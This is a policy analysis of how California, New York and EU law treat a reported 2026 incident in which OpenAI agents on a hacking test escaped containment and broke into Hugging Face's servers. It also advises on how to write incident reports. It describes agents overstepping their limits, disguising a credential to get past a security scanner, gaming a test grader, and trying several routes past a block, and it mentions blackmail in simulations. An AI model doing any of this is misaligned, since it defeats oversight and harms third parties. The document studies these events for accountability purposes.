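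Making an AI agent a legal person wouldn't have to free the people behind it from liability. Companies are legal persons, and courts can still hold their directors liable for some things. But shareholders normally lose only what they invested, and an AI agent could be set up to own very little. If an agent with $50,000 in its account did $10 million of damage, the victims could collect only half a percent of their loss from it. A legislature could require insurance or keep the developer liable as well, but then people and companies would be paying, and it can require that without making the agent a person. The pope's warning is sound as a point about responsibility, which is a separate question from whether an AI system could ever deserve rights for its own sake.

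### What California counts as an incident

A company can be to blame for an episode that it has no duty to report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not the developer has released them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

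| Kind of incident | What must also be true | Does the Hugging Face break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury results | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass | A single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of property damage | No |
| Loss of control of a model | It causes death or bodily injury | No |
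| A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that although the agents acted on other people's computers, their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stayed on OpenAI's throughout.

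SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", so whether an incident must be reported depends mostly on the harm threshold. An agent that its operator can't stop meets the threshold if it breaks one bystander's wrist, but not if it runs for a month and destroys $900 million worth of data without injuring anyone. That damage is also below the billion-dollar line for a catastrophic risk. The threshold spares officials many reports about deleted emails, but they may hear nothing about a serious failure until somebody is hurt.

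The deception category is the only one that can apply before any harm occurs. Its exception covers "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and "this behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer. Without the exception, a laboratory that tested for deception and found it might have to report its own experiment. Anthropic wouldn't have to report its blackmail simulations, both because of the exception and because the models threatened a fictional executive, not Anthropic. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so OpenAI couldn't easily use the exception to avoid reporting deception that appeared during the evaluation.

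It's less clear that the agents met the rest of the definition. They spent days looking for ways to make their flags seem honestly earned, but a test grader isn't obviously a control or a monitor. OpenAI's long-running model is a stronger candidate because it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner. Someone would still have to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

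The gaps are partly deliberate. According to an analysis published by the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill narrowed some incident categories "to those that actually result in harm". *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 53, now calls the law's failure to cover OpenAI's hack a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

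A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, through a portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The reports are confidential, so a company may have filed one even if none has been published.

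Large developers also have duties that don't depend on an incident. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers risks from their internal use of models, including models that get round oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* on a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments covering loss of control and hadn't done so. In an episode like the one at Hugging Face, it may be easier to show that a developer broke this kind of commitment than to show that a reportable incident occurred.

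### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so it didn't apply to any of the 2026 incidents.

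The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories, thresholds, and exception for evaluations as California, but sets a different deadline. A developer has 72 hours to report after determining that an incident has occurred, or after learning enough facts "to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by putting off its own conclusion.

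If the break-in had met the definition and both laws had been in force, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August in California and 23 July in New York, because OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. But an official might argue that the takeover of Artifactory, discovered on 5 July, was itself a reportable incident. New York's deadline would then have been 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

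The Act lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Private victims cannot sue under it, but they keep their rights under other laws. A developer may still argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm, and a company might one day claim that the factor was its own model. The clause leaves that argument open without endorsing it, and a developer would have trouble showing that a model it had trained and deployed was separate from its own conduct.

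There is no equivalent duty at the national level. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* points out that no US federal rule requires companies to report on internal models or on incidents involving them.

### The EU and its research exemption

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Article 55 requires them to evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against cyberattack, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. An incident is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to any of the following:

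- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Code of Practice adds deadlines for a first report, from two days for critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to property, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Unlike California's law, the Act sets no dollar amount or number of injuries at which harm becomes serious. A break-in could therefore qualify more easily, but whether it does is also easier to dispute.

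The main dispute is whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development work on a model before it goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers contest the Act's coverage on this ground. They have a point, because OpenAI's research model was for internal use only and the agents were taking a test.

There is also a reasonable case for applying the Act. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a publicly available version, so OpenAI already had duties concerning that model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to people familiar with the Commission's thinking, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

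The exclusion in Article 2 doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions either. That phrase was presumably written for deliberate trials, and nobody at OpenAI meant to test anything on Hugging Face. But the obvious reason for treating real-world tests differently is that they expose outsiders to risk, and these tests did. It would be strange if a company that ran a careful public trial had more duties than one whose private test accidentally reached outside systems. A court might still decide that the wording doesn't cover unintended tests.

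### Where the investigations stand

The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information but, as of 6 December 2026, has not announced a formal investigation of either. According to Bot Mutiny's account of Euronews' reporting, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Commission sent the requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said at the time that AI must remain under human "direction, oversight and control". Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the answers. Stanciuc puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's yearly sales.

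American authorities have gone further against OpenAI. Nguyen and colleagues list two federal inquiries into the Hugging Face incident as of early November, one by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and one in the Senate. By then, Alabama, California, Florida and Montana had each opened their own inquiry, and a group of states was acting jointly. Brinsa reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

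California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and then sued the company. The suit alleges that a lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) quotes the accusation that OpenAI made agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary" to protect users adequately.

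No court has yet ruled on these accusations, but they are evidence against the fear that talk of rogue agents will stop officials from pursuing companies. Headlines call the agents rogue, yet the attorney general is suing their developer over its safeguards. The lawsuit also shows that a company can be sued over an incident outside SB 53's reporting categories.

### Writing the incident report

Someone writing up an incident can easily take sides by accident. In August, OpenAI wrote that its models "circumvented controls" while "operating under reduced safeguards". Both phrases are accurate, but they describe only what the models did. A reader would not learn from that passage that OpenAI itself had reduced the safeguards.

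Language that treats the agent as a tool can mislead too. "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" suggests that somebody at OpenAI intended it. It's safer to describe the conduct and put the people back in:

| Common wording | What it suggests without evidence | A plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| The agent went rogue | It had been reliable, and nobody could have known | The agent broke into a server that its instructions put off limits |
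| The agent escaped | The barrier was sound | The agent reached the internet through a service that the company had connected |
| The model was misaligned | The cause lay only in the model | The operator asked for one thing and the agent pursued another; the cause is under investigation |
| The software malfunctioned | A random fault, unlikely to recur | The agent tried four routes past the block |
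| Staff approved the run | They understood what they were approving | The on-call engineer saw the alert and advised that the run could continue |

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides important issues. That is usually true, but the word sometimes stands for a fact worth reporting. The Foundation for American Innovation uses it and explains that the agents reached Hugging Face's networks without any human's knowledge or approval. A report can state that fact without the word. "Misaligned" is more defensible as a technical term, provided the writer says which goal conflicted with whose intentions and doesn't offer the label as an explanation.

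The report should also include these facts about people's decisions, by role if not by name:

- who set the task, and exactly what the instructions said
- who gave the agent its access, and who removed or weakened any safeguard, and why
- which warnings people received, on what dates, and what they did about them
- who decided to continue, restart or stop the agent, and what they knew at the time
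- when the company told the people affected

A report should say who gave each warning before the incident, whether it exists in writing and who read it. IAPS cites media reports that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to incidents like this one. Nguyen and colleagues write that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. A dismissal doesn't by itself prove that managers ignored a warning or fired someone for giving it.

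If people disagree about whether an event was a loss of control, the writer should first describe what happened without using that term. The writer should then give each classification with the definition or law behind it, since an event can be a loss of control under the UN panel's definition and still not be reportable in California. If the legal position is arguable, it's better to report on time and say why it is arguable than to wait for certainty. Both California and New York let a developer amend its report later, and New York expressly lets it keep disputing who was responsible.

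For the Hugging Face break-in, the opening of such a report might read:

> AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI began reaching the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Their instructions limited them to one named weakness in an assigned program. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and had connected the test network to a service with internet access. On-call staff learned on 27 June that agents were misusing that service, but advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and nobody began stopping these runs until 19 July. We class this as a temporary loss of control under the UN panel's definition, counting a stop as reliable only if it comes within a day. We know of no death, injury or billion-dollar loss that would make it a critical safety incident in California. We are reporting it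 because the category for deceiving a developer might apply.
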